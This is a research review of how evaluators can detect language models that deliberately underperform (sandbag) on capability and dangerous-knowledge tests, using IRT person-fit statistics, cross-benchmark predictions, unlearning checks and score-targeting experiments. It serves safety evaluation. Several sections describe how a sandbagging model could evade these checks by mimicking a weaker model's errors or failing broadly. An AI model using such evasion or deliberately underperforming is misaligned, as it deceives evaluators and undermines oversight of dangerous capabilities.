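Other feigners exaggerate the effect of difficulty. Orthey and colleagues describe a patient who had to recognize a five-digit number after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. The patient scored at chance after the shortest delay and below chance after the longer ones, even though the delays made so little difference that a five-year-old beat chance at all three. The healthy feigners in Liu and colleagues' memory study also missed too many of the hard questions, since honest volunteers missed almost none of them.

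Orthey and colleagues then tested whether apparent difficulty affects deliberate errors. They asked students to feign red-green color blindness and to pick the green square from a red and green pair, 100 times. For 36 students, all trying to make their mix of right and wrong answers look random, the squares varied from vivid to faint. This should make no difference to someone who can't tell the two colors apart. Yet for 10 of the 36, errors had a statistically significant relationship with how faint the squares were, which would happen for only 5 percent of random guessers. The relationship was in one direction for six students and in the opposite direction for four.

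So deliberate errors can make a performance curve too flat, too steep or upside down, but in most of these 36 students they left no detectable trace. An evaluator who looks only for a flat curve will miss some feigners.

### A commercial test built on the curve

Frederick later developed the idea into the Validity Indicator Profile, a test with 100 picture puzzles and 78 word questions, all with two options. In *Validity Indicator Profile resources*, a review hosted by the test's publisher, Gamache explains that even people with brain damage typically get well over 80 percent of the easiest questions right. On the hardest ones, people who are trying get only about 30 percent because they pick tempting wrong options, so someone who guesses at random will do better.

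An abnormal curve does not always mean malingering. Frederick and Crosby (2000), in *Development and Validation of the Validity Indicator Profile*, distinguish three invalid response styles: malingering (high effort to answer incorrectly), carelessness (low effort to answer correctly), and an "irrelevant" style (low effort to answer incorrectly). The test counts only high effort to answer correctly as valid.

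The developers chose cutoffs that passed 90 percent of the honest people in one sample, and then tried them on new groups. Gamache gives the results for the picture puzzles:

| Group | Share flagged as invalid |
|---|---|
| Healthy, trying their best | 7% |
| Brain injury, presumed honest | 26% |
| Healthy, feigning with coaching | 75% |
| Suspected malingerers | 45% |

Coached feigners were flagged about 11 times as often as healthy honest people, but only about 3 times as often as patients with brain injuries. The test classified 14 of the 16 wrongly flagged patients as careless, and Gamache suggests that the injury itself may cause a lack of effort. Nobody knew for certain which of the suspected malingerers were feigning, so the 45 percent is hard to interpret. The result for the patients is more worrying for applying the method to AI, because a cutoff that works for one honest population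 may flag far more people in another, and evaluators understand the differences between language models much less well than they understand brain injuries.

### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

To draw a performance curve for a language model, an evaluator needs to know how hard each question is. Item response theory (IRT) estimates this from the answers of many test-takers. Gan and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both use a version with two numbers for each question:

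P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. The further ability exceeds difficulty, the higher the chance, and discrimination controls how quickly it rises.

If a question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, test-takers with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 have a 27, 50 and 73 percent chance of getting it right. If its discrimination is 3, their chances are 5, 50 and 95 percent. A wrong answer from the strongest of the three is therefore much more surprising when the discrimination is 3. These differences matter in practice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark they studied.

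Researchers estimate these numbers from a table that records which models got which questions right. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the whole table. A question that nearly every model solves gets a low difficulty, and one that strong models solve and weak models miss gets a high discrimination.

Evaluators have to estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of other models, preferably ones similar to the model being tested. Asking people to rate the questions would be simpler, but a question that is easy for people may be hard for a language model. For example, a child can count the letters in a word, but chatbots that could write working programs have miscounted them, partly because they process text in chunks that often span several letters. If an evaluator used human ratings, a model that made this mistake unintentionally would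 seem to have missed an easy question on purpose.

Even then the estimates can be rough. Gan and colleagues had only twelve test-takers, the six Qwen models at two settings each, and got usable difficulties for only 339 of the 492 multiple-choice questions. If every test-taker solves a question, or none does, we can tell only that it is very easy or very hard for that group. In a check with simulated data, a pool of about this size recovered the order of the difficulties well, with a rank correlation near 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match), but recovered the discriminations less well, at about 0.60. Gan and colleagues therefore used the difficulties only to sort questions into an easy, a medium and a hard third.

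Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that estimates of the questions' discrimination were unstable even with 192 models. They randomly split the models into two halves and picked the 25 questions that looked most discriminating in one half. On one benchmark, these questions kept only 28 percent of their apparent discrimination in the other half. A correction that pulls extreme estimates toward ordinary values raised this to 68 percent. A new test of a rare skill, which only a handful of models have taken, provides much less data for these estimates.

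### What training did to the curve

Gan and colleagues used the items' difficulties to compare the Qwen model whose score they had lowered through training with the naturally weaker reference model. The table shows the results on multiple-choice questions at the setting where the two models were about equally accurate.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third | Correlation with difficulty |
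|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 98% | 95% | 62% | −0.52 |
| Reduced | 75% | 78% | 80% | 41% | −0.35 |
| Weak reference | 73% | 83% | 87% | 15% | −0.60 |

The overall figures also include questions without a usable difficulty. The last column measures how closely success follows difficulty. It is 0 if a model is equally likely to solve easy and hard questions, and it becomes more negative as the right answers concentrate on the easy ones.

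The reduced model missed more of the easy questions than the weak reference did but solved far more of the hard ones, so its accuracy fell too little as the questions got harder. In the hardest third, it scored 41 percent and the reference scored 15 percent, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

Gan and colleagues also calculated the correlation that random failure would produce at the same accuracy, and got −0.27. Random failure still gives a negative correlation because the original model already made most of its mistakes on hard questions, and adding errors at random does not erase that pattern. If the original model had lost right answers at random until its overall accuracy matched the reduced model's, it would have scored about 83 percent on the easy third, 81 percent on the medium third and 53 percent on the hard third.

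The reduced model's errors therefore fell between random failure and real weakness. They may have been closer to random than they appear, because a correlation based on 247 questions is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction, and −0.35 is only 0.08 from −0.27.

The comparison with the weak reference probably exaggerates the difference, because the reference, like the original model, was one of the six models whose answers set the difficulties. Each question the reference missed counted as harder for that reason, so its errors were bound to follow difficulty to some extent. The reduced model's answers did not affect the difficulties. An equally weak model from outside the six would probably have shown a correlation closer to zero than −0.60, although the data are not enough to determine how much closer. Gan and colleagues also trained each version only once, so another run might have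 given somewhat different numbers.

The flat curve also seems to depend on the answer format. Much of the flatness came from the reduced model's tendency to answer D. On the tool tasks, which have no lettered answers, the reduced model's correlation with difficulty was −0.69 at one setting, and its curve resembled that of the weak reference, so comparing the curves alone would not have revealed the underperformance on those tasks.

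### How surprising is a set of answers?

Sorting questions into thirds loses detail that a person-fit statistic keeps by using every answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one called l_z, which psychometricians developed in the 1980s for human tests.

Let P_i be the chance that the test-taker gets question i right, according to the IRT formula, and let x_i be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The calculation has four steps:

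1. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers that the test-taker actually gave: l = Σ [x_i ln P_i + (1 − x_i) ln(1 − P_i)].
2. Work out the average value of l for honest test-takers with these chances: E = Σ [P_i ln P_i + (1 − P_i) ln(1 − P_i)].
3. Work out how much l varies among them: V = Σ P_i (1 − P_i) [ln(P_i / (1 − P_i))]².
4. Express the difference in standard deviations: l_z = (l − E) / √V.

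A value near 0 is typical of an honest test-taker, and a strongly negative value means the answers were much less probable than usual.

Suppose a model with an ability of 0 takes a test of six questions, each with a discrimination of 1. If the difficulties are about −2.9, −2.2, −1.4, 1.4, 2.2 and 2.9, the model's chances of answering correctly are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. These chances give an E of −2.05 and a √V of 1.52. The table compares three ways of getting three questions right.

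| Questions answered correctly | Probability of the pattern | l | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three easiest | 0.47 | −0.76 | +0.85 |
| The two easiest and the fourth | 0.03 | −3.53 | −0.98 |
| The three hardest | 0.000001 | −13.82 | −7.7 |

All three patterns have the same raw score and, because the questions have equal discriminations, the same estimated ability. Only the person-fit statistic, l_z, separates them. It is most extreme in the last row, whose pattern an honest model would produce once in a million tests. In the middle row, missing the third question and getting the fourth right instead lowers l_z by almost two standard deviations, but an honest model would do that about 3 percent of the time.

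An evaluator still has to choose a threshold for flagging a model. On a long test, if ability is known, about 10 percent of honest test-takers should score below −1.28. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead set their threshold at −0.87, because the lowest tenth of 171 models answering normally scored below that value. One likely reason for the difference is that they estimated each model's ability from the same answers they were checking, which makes the answers look more ordinary than they are. The textbook threshold of −1.28 would have flagged fewer honest models and probably missed more of the suspicious runs.

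The item difficulties had also come partly from the same models. A new kind of model might look odd more than one time in ten, as the patients with brain injuries did on Frederick's test.

### A test of inconsistent refusals

The best detection rates for this kind of check come from an experiment that measured refusals rather than hidden skills. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a model gets a point for each refusal. "Ability" here means a tendency to refuse, and a "difficult" item is a request that only the strictest models refuse. Prompting the models to be cautious therefore raised their scores, whereas sandbagging on a capability test would lower them.

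When the researchers limited the extra caution to one category of harm, they chose the one in which the model had been weakest. With the cutoff at −0.87, the person-fit test gave these results:

| Where the extra caution applied | Runs flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One category of harm (targeted) | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase (triggered) | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Every request (uniform) | 11 of 31 | 35% |

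The person-fit test did well on the targeted and triggered runs because those models became inconsistent. They refused requests that a model of their estimated strictness would usually accept, while still accepting others that such a model would usually refuse. Models that became cautious about everything looked like stricter models, and the test compares a model only with others of the same estimated strictness.

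The wording of the prompt made a large difference in the uniform runs. The test flagged 4 of 21 runs with a plain instruction or an assigned persona, but 7 of 10 with a prompt based on incentives. These rates are imprecise because there were so few runs.

The comparison with a model's past record, which used a 40-item test, filled most of this gap. Extra caution on every request raised the estimate by a median of 1.69. On an item with a discrimination of 1, that would raise a refusal rate of 50 percent to about 84 percent. The comparison flagged 84 percent of the uniform runs, including all those with the plain and persona prompts that person-fit had missed. The targeted and triggered prompts raised the estimate by only 0.24 to 0.35, which would raise the same 50 percent refusal rate to between 56 and 59 percent. Both tests were therefore needed to reach the combined detection rate of 94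 to 97 percent.

In principle, the person-fit test should also work on a capability test, because the formula penalizes unexpected failures as heavily as unexpected successes. The detection rates may not carry over, though. A model that follows an instruction to be cautious does not need to decide how a weaker model would answer and has no reason to hide the change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how well the statistic finds models that answer inconsistently, and they acknowledge that they did not test models that had learned to evade detection.

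Comparing a model with its past ability has a further weakness on capability tests, because it requires an earlier result that the evaluator trusts and a new model has none. A model that has sandbagged since its first evaluation will show no drop from its earlier scores.

A model's ability can also change for innocent reasons, such as the hosting company updating the model or changing the software that runs it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one model available over the internet gave different answers than it had two months earlier on about a third of the questions in one benchmark, far more than ordinary variation would explain.

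### Honest models also miss easy questions

Language models have a reputation for failing at simple tasks while succeeding at difficult ones. If they all did this to a large extent, an odd performance curve would not be a sign of sandbagging. In the experiments above, honest models' accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but only loosely. The weak reference in Gan and colleagues' study missed 17 percent of the questions in the easy third and solved 15 percent of those in the hard third. It did slightly better on the medium third than on the easy one. A few missed easy questions are therefore normal, and an evaluator should worry only if a model misses many more of them than honest models of similar ability do.

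The IRT formula gives each test-taker a single ability, which may be the wrong description of an honest model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single underlying ability accounted for only 47 percent of the variation in how models performed on eight safety benchmarks, while three accounted for 77 percent. Models that did well on a benchmark of truthfulness tended to do worse on one of the benchmarks that rewarded refusing harmful requests.

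Tests of knowledge can have the same problem. On a test that mixes chemistry and programming, a model trained mainly on code may miss easy chemistry questions and solve hard programming ones. Its overall l_z could then be very low even though it tried on every question. An evaluator can avoid this by analyzing each subject separately, but each analysis will then have fewer questions, which will make real sandbagging harder to detect.

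A similar problem arises if the suspected model comes from a different family than the models used to set the difficulty ratings. Gan and colleagues' ratings reflect which items are hard for Qwen models. Another developer's model, trained on other data, may do poorly on items that every Qwen model does well on.

Some apparent errors on easy questions are grading mistakes. The two annotators in Gan and colleagues' study judged that 16.5 percent of the reduced model's answers they examined, and 17.5 percent of the weak reference's, were actually correct. Because the rates were similar, they did not distort the comparison between the two models, but when only one suspect model is being tested, such mistakes could look like deliberate failures. On the programming tasks, some answers also hit the length limit before the model had finished, which lowered its accuracy without showing a lack of skill.

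Unexpected successes on hard questions can also have innocent causes. A model may have seen the question and its answer during training, or guessed correctly. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing about the hardest quarter of the questions will still get about a quarter of them right by guessing. The two-number IRT formula doesn't account for this, because its predicted chance of success falls toward zero as difficulty increases.

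An evaluator can check some of these explanations by reading the model's answers to the easy questions it missed, correcting any grading errors, and asking the questions again in different words. If the model then gets most of them right, the original failures are weak evidence about its ability, but they may have been slips or random sabotage. If it keeps missing them, the cause may be a real gap in ability or deliberate failure that follows a consistent rule. Checking whether honest models with similar training miss the same questions can help tell these two causes apart.

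### What a model would have to do to hide it

To make its accuracy fall naturally as questions get harder, a sandbagging model has to miss the questions that a weaker model would miss. Its own accuracy is only a partial guide to which questions those are. In Gan and colleagues' study, the original model also did worst on the hardest third of the questions, but it still solved 62 percent of them, while the weak reference model solved only 15 percent. To pass for the reference, the original model would have had to identify the many questions that it could solve but the weaker model couldn't, and miss most of them while still answering nearly all of the easy ones correctly.

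Mistakes in judging difficulty would flatten the curve. Suppose a model's difficulty estimates correlate at 0.6 with the real difficulties for a weaker model, and its successes depend on difficulty only through those estimates. If its successes correlate at −0.60 with its estimates, they will correlate at only about −0.36 with the real difficulties. The model could compensate by following its estimates more strictly when choosing which items to fail, but then its answers would track those estimates more closely than an honest model's answers track difficulty.

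A set of answers that follows difficulty perfectly is also suspicious. On a test with 60 questions, ten at each of the six difficulties in the earlier example, a model that solves the 30 easiest and misses the rest would have an l_z of about +2.7. An honest model with the same ability would give that set of answers only once in about 2,000 tests. An evaluator who flags only low values, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, would miss it. To look natural, a model would have to miss an occasional easy question and solve an occasional hard one, at about the right rates. It would also have to answer consistently when the evaluator repeats a question, even though it may not remember its earlier answer.

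None of these experiments directly measured whether a language model can predict which questions a weaker one would miss. The students in Omer and Braw's study noticed that their task was getting harder and still failed to adjust their accuracy, so awareness of difficulty may not be enough to make deliberate errors track it. When Gan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to imitate a model with one or two billion parameters, it still answered about 98 percent of the questions correctly. It may have been unable to judge what such a model would find hard, or it may simply not have followed the instruction. The beginner persona lowered its score substantially, but the analysis covered accuracy and the choice of letters, not whether the mistakes fell on the harder questions.

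A sandbagging model may not need to judge how hard the items are. Most of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' uniform runs escaped the person-fit test only because the models applied one instruction to every request. A developer can also supply the right errors by training a model on a weaker model's actual answers, as Gan and colleagues did. On the tool tasks, this was enough to give the reduced model a natural-looking curve.

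## Is failure confined to dangerous capabilities a sign of sandbagging?

A model whose mistakes look natural within one test may still have an unusual pattern of scores across several. Language models that do well on one standard test usually do well on others, so an evaluator can use a model's general scores to predict its scores on questions about hazardous biology or computer attacks. If the model scores far below the prediction on those questions and nowhere else, it may be hiding the skills that would worry the evaluator most.

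According to Cacioli, van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that frontier models could fail dangerous-capability tests when told to, while keeping their general performance. But models that aren't sandbagging can show the same pattern, sometimes because their developers worked to create it.

### How closely the scores move together

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a widely used test of dangerous knowledge. It consists of four-option questions, and *ICCU* (2026) reports 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material without revealing the material itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test, reasons that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but this inference holds only if the model was trying to answer correctly.

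*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how well general ability predicts WMDP scores in 26 chat models. It combined twelve general benchmarks into one capabilities score, weighted so that the models' combined scores differed as much as possible. One of the twelve was MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The combined score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results on the twelve benchmarks.

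The general capability score had a rank correlation with WMDP of 0.875 for biology, 0.860 for cybersecurity and 0.811 for chemistry. The paper reports these as negative because it counts dangerous knowledge as a lack of safety. A score that captures 71 percent of the variation in a set of benchmarks correlates at roughly 0.84 with a typical one of them, so WMDP behaved much like another general benchmark.

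Those models are now old, but scores on general benchmarks are still correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79, with positive correlations between every pair of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so their findings are not independent. Neither study included a test of dangerous capabilities.

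Correlations like these can make prediction look easier than it is. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median of 0.73 and warns that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test, but that does little to help predict how two models released in the same month will compare. Some pairs of benchmarks are also barely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. An evaluator who wants to predict a model's hacking ability from its knowledge scores should first check that the prediction works for other models.

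### How large a shortfall is suspicious

Suppose that comparable models average 70 percent on WMDP's biology questions, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A new model's general score is one standard deviation above average. If we treat the rank correlation of 0.875 as an ordinary correlation, r, we get

predicted score = 70 + r × 1 × 10 = 78.75

prediction error = 10 × √(1 − r²) = 4.8 points

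The prediction error is the typical distance between an honest model's actual score and the prediction. If the new model scores 64 percent, it falls 14.75 points short of its prediction, or about three prediction errors. If honest models' scores follow a bell curve around their predictions, about one in 900 would fall that far short. With the chemistry correlation of 0.811 and the same scores, about one in 125 would.

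The error of 0.48 standard deviations here is realistic. Zhu predicted models' scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from their average on the other benchmarks, and the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. Adding more questions would hardly reduce the error, because luck moves a score by only about one point on a test with 1,273 questions. Most of the error comes from real differences between models with similar general ability.

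Some of those differences reflect what developers choose to work on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a small second pattern in benchmark scores, after general capability, that separates Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models are relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, but a developer that neglects biology could easily produce a model that is weak in biology.

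Evaluators can make a closer comparison with harmless tests that require similar knowledge. The biosecurity organization SecureBio has one test on routine molecular biology and another on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, both modeled on the same earlier test. In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 56.2 percent on the routine test and 64.7 percent on the pathogen test, so it showed no obvious shortfall on the dangerous material. The two tests may differ in difficulty, though, so evaluators should also compare other models' scores on both.

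Developers already compare their models' dangerous capabilities with those of similar models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that a Meta coding model performed no better on chemical and biological tests than open models with similar capabilities. Such a result is normally reassuring, but performance far below that of similar models would be a reason to investigate further.

The estimate of one in 900 also assumes that honest models score below their predicted results only for small, ordinary reasons. But one honest model in 20 might have a large shortfall because it refuses dangerous questions or its developer removed the knowledge. In that case, the sign would be at most 20 times as likely in a sandbagging model as in an honest one, even if every sandbagging model showed it. The strength of this evidence therefore depends mostly on whether the evaluator can rule out refusals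 and removed knowledge.

### Refusals counted as wrong answers

Counting refusals as errors can push a score below the answer-key floor. It can also make a model score lower on dangerous tests than on harmless ones, because developers train most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. In SecureBio's comparison, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions on the pathogen test, but on those it did answer, it scored higher than the newer GPT-5.5.

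Less frequent refusals can also affect a score. On a test of rare expert knowledge in biology, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2 percent on the questions it answered and refused about 16 percent of all questions. Counting those refusals as zeros would lower its score to about 53 percent. That ten-point loss is not evidence about what the model knows, yet it is two-thirds as large as the shortfall in the worked example.

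Refusals can even make a family of models seem to get worse. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones in the same family on its index of biological capability because developers have added safeguards. Safeguards may also change without a new model release. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, scores on a test of refusals changed from one day to the next.

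An evaluator can start by setting aside the refusals and reading the answers. This works well if the model refuses few questions, but the questions it answers may be easier than the ones it refuses. If the model answers only a tenth of a test, the evaluator also has little data.

It is better to test a version of the model without safeguards. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or refusal training, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results from before and after adding safeguards. If the shortfall disappears without safeguards, refusal probably caused it. Otherwise, the evaluator has to look for another cause.

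On multiple-choice tests, evaluators can also avoid written refusals by scoring the likelihood the model gives to each option instead of having it write a reply. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring WMDP's chemistry questions this way. However, training can change these likelihoods too, so a low score could still understate what the model knows.

Some answers are hard to classify as refusals or attempts. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 protein-design tasks that could have harmful uses. The model often said it could not help, then continued with a supposedly safer alternative that included correct answers to the original task. In one task, every run contained a refusal, yet some runs still earned points. GPT-5.5 refused openly in these cases, but a model that gives a vague or incomplete answer without saying that it is holding back is much harder to tell apart from one that does not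 know the answer.

### Knowledge the model never learned

A developer can keep a model ignorant of dangerous material by removing that material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered this way. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, about 8 or 9 percent of the total. A milder version used a second program in the final stage of training to restore documents that had been flagged unnecessarily.

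The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it got about 50 percent of WMDP's biology questions right. When they scored each possible answer without showing the model the other options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Yet the filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered model on MMLU's subjects outside biology and on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. They lacked the biology knowledge, but an evaluator who saw only these scores could suspect them of sandbagging.

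The ordinary multiple-choice version of the test makes ignorance harder to recognize. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, so a capable model that had never seen the material might still score well above 25 percent by using such shortcuts. To reduce the problem, they made a smaller test of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. If a model that is good at spotting shortcuts scored near 25 percent on the full test, missing knowledge alone would probably not explain the result.

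The developer's records are the simplest way to check whether filtering explains a shortfall. But an outside evaluator may not have access to them, and O'Brien and colleagues note that developers who mention filtering publicly do not say exactly what they removed.

Another check is to give the model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read it. If a model still fails when given the answer, but can answer similar questions about harmless passages, ignorance is a poor explanation. Success is less informative, because a sandbagging model might answer these questions correctly to suggest that it had only lacked the information.

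An evaluator can also ask about harmless facts from documents that the filter would have removed. A model trained on the filtered data should miss many of these, but a model hiding only dangerous knowledge has no reason to.

If the evaluator can train the model, how quickly it recovers the missing capability is another clue. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens, or small chunks of text, from papers on the hazardous topics, and the models still failed to learn much of the knowledge. By contrast, Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of every sandbagging model in their auditing game by training it on a single correct demonstration of the task. One example can't teach a model a whole subject, so a sudden recovery across many questions means the knowledge was already there. However, Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models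 may be unusually easy to unlock, so a failure to recover would not rule out sandbagging.

### Knowledge that unlearning only hides

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses something it has learned. Researchers often judge the result by whether WMDP scores fall while general scores stay the same, and *ICCU* uses MMLU to check for accidental damage to other abilities. Unlearning is therefore supposed to produce a gap between scores on the two benchmarks.

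O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models changed by circuit breaking, a related method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text while preserving its processing of ordinary text. Circuit breaking lowered hazardous-biology scores about as well as filtering did, slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the researchers scored each answer separately. Both methods had a similarly small effect on general benchmarks.

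Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly raised the circuit-broken models' biology scores but did not improve the filtered models' scores. The new text did not teach the hazardous material, so circuit breaking had hidden much of the knowledge without erasing it. Models with circuit breaking also did poorly when given the passage containing the answer, unlike models with filtering alone.

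These tests can distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge, but they are less useful for telling unlearning from sandbagging, because a sandbagging model also has hidden knowledge and might fail even when given the passage. O'Brien and colleagues did not try the tests on models known to be sandbagging. An evaluator would need the developer's records to learn whether anyone had applied an unlearning method, and would then have to check that the method explains why the model fails those particular questions.

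The low score is not safe to rely on, even if there is a documented attempt at unlearning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that lower benchmark scores do not show that dangerous capabilities are completely or robustly gone. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind, so anyone who can download and train the model may be able to recover the knowledge.

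Shallow unlearning counts as sandbagging only if the developer used the low score to mislead an auditor, knowing that the method had merely hidden the knowledge. A developer who sincerely tried to erase the knowledge could end up with an identical model, so the model's behavior would not show whether its developer had been honest.

### Trouble with specialized tasks

Tests of dangerous capabilities increasingly require models to carry out long tasks with unfamiliar software, whereas many general benchmarks consist only of questions. A model may have the necessary knowledge but still fail because it can't use the tools properly. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes, such as submitting a program with the wrong indentation, which can stop a Python program from running.

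An evaluator can test this explanation by giving the model a harmless task that needs the same software, such as designing an ordinary protein instead of one with a dangerous use. If the model makes the same mistakes, the tools are probably the problem. If it uses the software well on the harmless task but badly on the dangerous one, poor tool use no longer explains the difference. The evaluator can also correct the indentation or give clearer instructions and see whether the score rises.

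A rise in the score does not prove that the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one demonstration sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform. Those models may only have needed an example of what the task required. To use a rise as evidence, an evaluator has to know how much honest models improve with the same help, on both dangerous and harmless tasks. A gain of 15 points on dangerous tasks is weak evidence of sandbagging if the model gains just as much on harmless ones.

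### Failing narrowly or failing broadly

A sandbagging model can narrow a gap between benchmarks by also doing worse on general tests. The table uses the earlier worked example to show how much worse it would have to do. It keeps the biology score at 64 percent and lowers the general score, which is measured in standard deviations from the average.

| General score | Predicted biology score | Shortfall | Shortfall in prediction errors |
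|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above average | 79% | 15 points | 3.0 |
| 0.5 above average | 74% | 10 points | 2.1 |
| Average | 70% | 6 points | 1.2 |
| 0.7 below average | 64% | None | 0 |

To remove the gap, the model would have to lower its general score by 1.7 standard deviations. Lowering it only to average would leave a shortfall of 1.2 prediction errors, which would still look fairly normal because about one honest model in nine would have a shortfall at least that large, but even this smaller reduction would make a strong model look mediocre.

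A developer would probably notice if a new model scored far below its predecessor, and would look for a fault in its training. Newer models usually score higher, and Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind benchmark scores. The developer also sees how well the model writes code or answers customers' questions in ordinary use. The low scores become suspicious if the model does much better there than on the tests. If it underperforms in ordinary use too, it is much less useful, and the developer may retrain or replace it.

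A model could compromise by failing at all of biology rather than just the dangerous parts. To exclude biology, O'Brien and colleagues used a subset of MMLU that omits only four of its 57 subjects. If a model lost 20 points on each of those four and none elsewhere, its average across all 57 would fall by 1.4 points. A comparison between dangerous and harmless biology might also look normal. But the model would be unusually weak in biology compared with chemistry or medicine, and biologists who used it for ordinary work might notice.

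This compromise would also resemble the effect of an overly broad data filter, so the evaluator would again need to know what was in the training data. A developer that had trained the model to sandbag could claim to have used such a filter. An outside evaluator could not rely on that developer to report a suspicious drop from an earlier version, and would have to compare the model's results with those of its public predecessors and with its performance for customers.

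The auditing game included both a narrow sandbagger and a broad one. Narrow failure is easier to find if the evaluator has good harmless tasks for comparison, much as the person-fit test detected models that changed their behavior on only one category of questions. When a model fails broadly, its scores on dangerous and harmless tasks fall together, so the evaluator needs evidence from outside the current tests.

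## Can a score be suspiciously close to a target?

A model that hides its ability may get a score that looks chosen. The score could be a round number such as 50 percent, or fall just under a threshold that a developer has published as a sign of danger. The model's scores could also be almost the same on every batch of questions, when chance alone should make them vary more. To produce these patterns on purpose, the model or whoever trained it must control the score precisely.

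### Aiming at a score

Gan and colleagues told several models what percentage of multiple-choice questions to answer correctly. In the prompt, they called the percentage a hard requirement and explained that each question would come separately, so the model had to decide each time whether to answer correctly. For comparison, they adjusted the strength of the extra weights that made their Qwen model worse. They used half of the questions to find the right strength and the other half to check the result.

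The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The trained model was asked for a share of its original score, so "80%" means a target of about 71 percent correct.

| Request | Claude Opus 5, told | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told | Qwen3.5-4B, told | Qwen3.5-4B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 97.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| 80% | 98.0 | 96.8 | about 90 | 72.2 |
| 60% | 98.0 | 91.6 | about 90 | 55.9 |
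| 40% | 22.4 | 12.8 | 89.6 | about 36 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 1.2 | – | – |
| 20% | 1.2 | – | – | 23.7 |

Claude and Gemini missed every target by more than 15 points. Both stayed near their usual scores until the target dropped below 50 percent, then fell far below the target. Qwen hardly responded to the instruction. The trained model missed its 80 percent target by 1.1 points and its 60 percent target by 2.6, an average of 1.9. Chance would move a score by about 3 points on the 245 questions used for checking, so the model could hardly have done better. It could not reach the lowest target because its score stopped falling at the answer-key floor.

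Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found a similarly abrupt change in a much simpler task. They asked language models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each probability. When the requested probability of "1" was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer in only 2 of 100 calls. It almost never answered "1" when the requested probability was below 50 percent and almost always did when it was above. Setting the model's randomness to the maximum made essentially no difference, and seven other models behaved the same way.

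A model that treated test questions like this would get nearly all of them right when asked for 60 percent and nearly all of them wrong when asked for 40 percent, which is roughly what Claude and Gemini did. But Gan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two models may instead have resisted giving wrong answers until the request became extreme.

The models in Yang and Zhang's study often identified the best strategy. In one problem, all five models tested worked out that they should choose gene A 40 percent of the time, then almost never chose it. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same gap between stating a probability and following it.

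Researchers who use language models to simulate students have a related problem, because the models often get too many answers right. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, gave three models 379 algebra questions and told them to answer as students at five levels, from near-expert to struggling. The models got 96.8 to 100 percent right at every level. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), the strongest models scored nearly 98 percent when simulating pupils, while real pupils averaged 68.7 percent. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) found that most models lost less than 5 percent of their accuracy when told to underperform.

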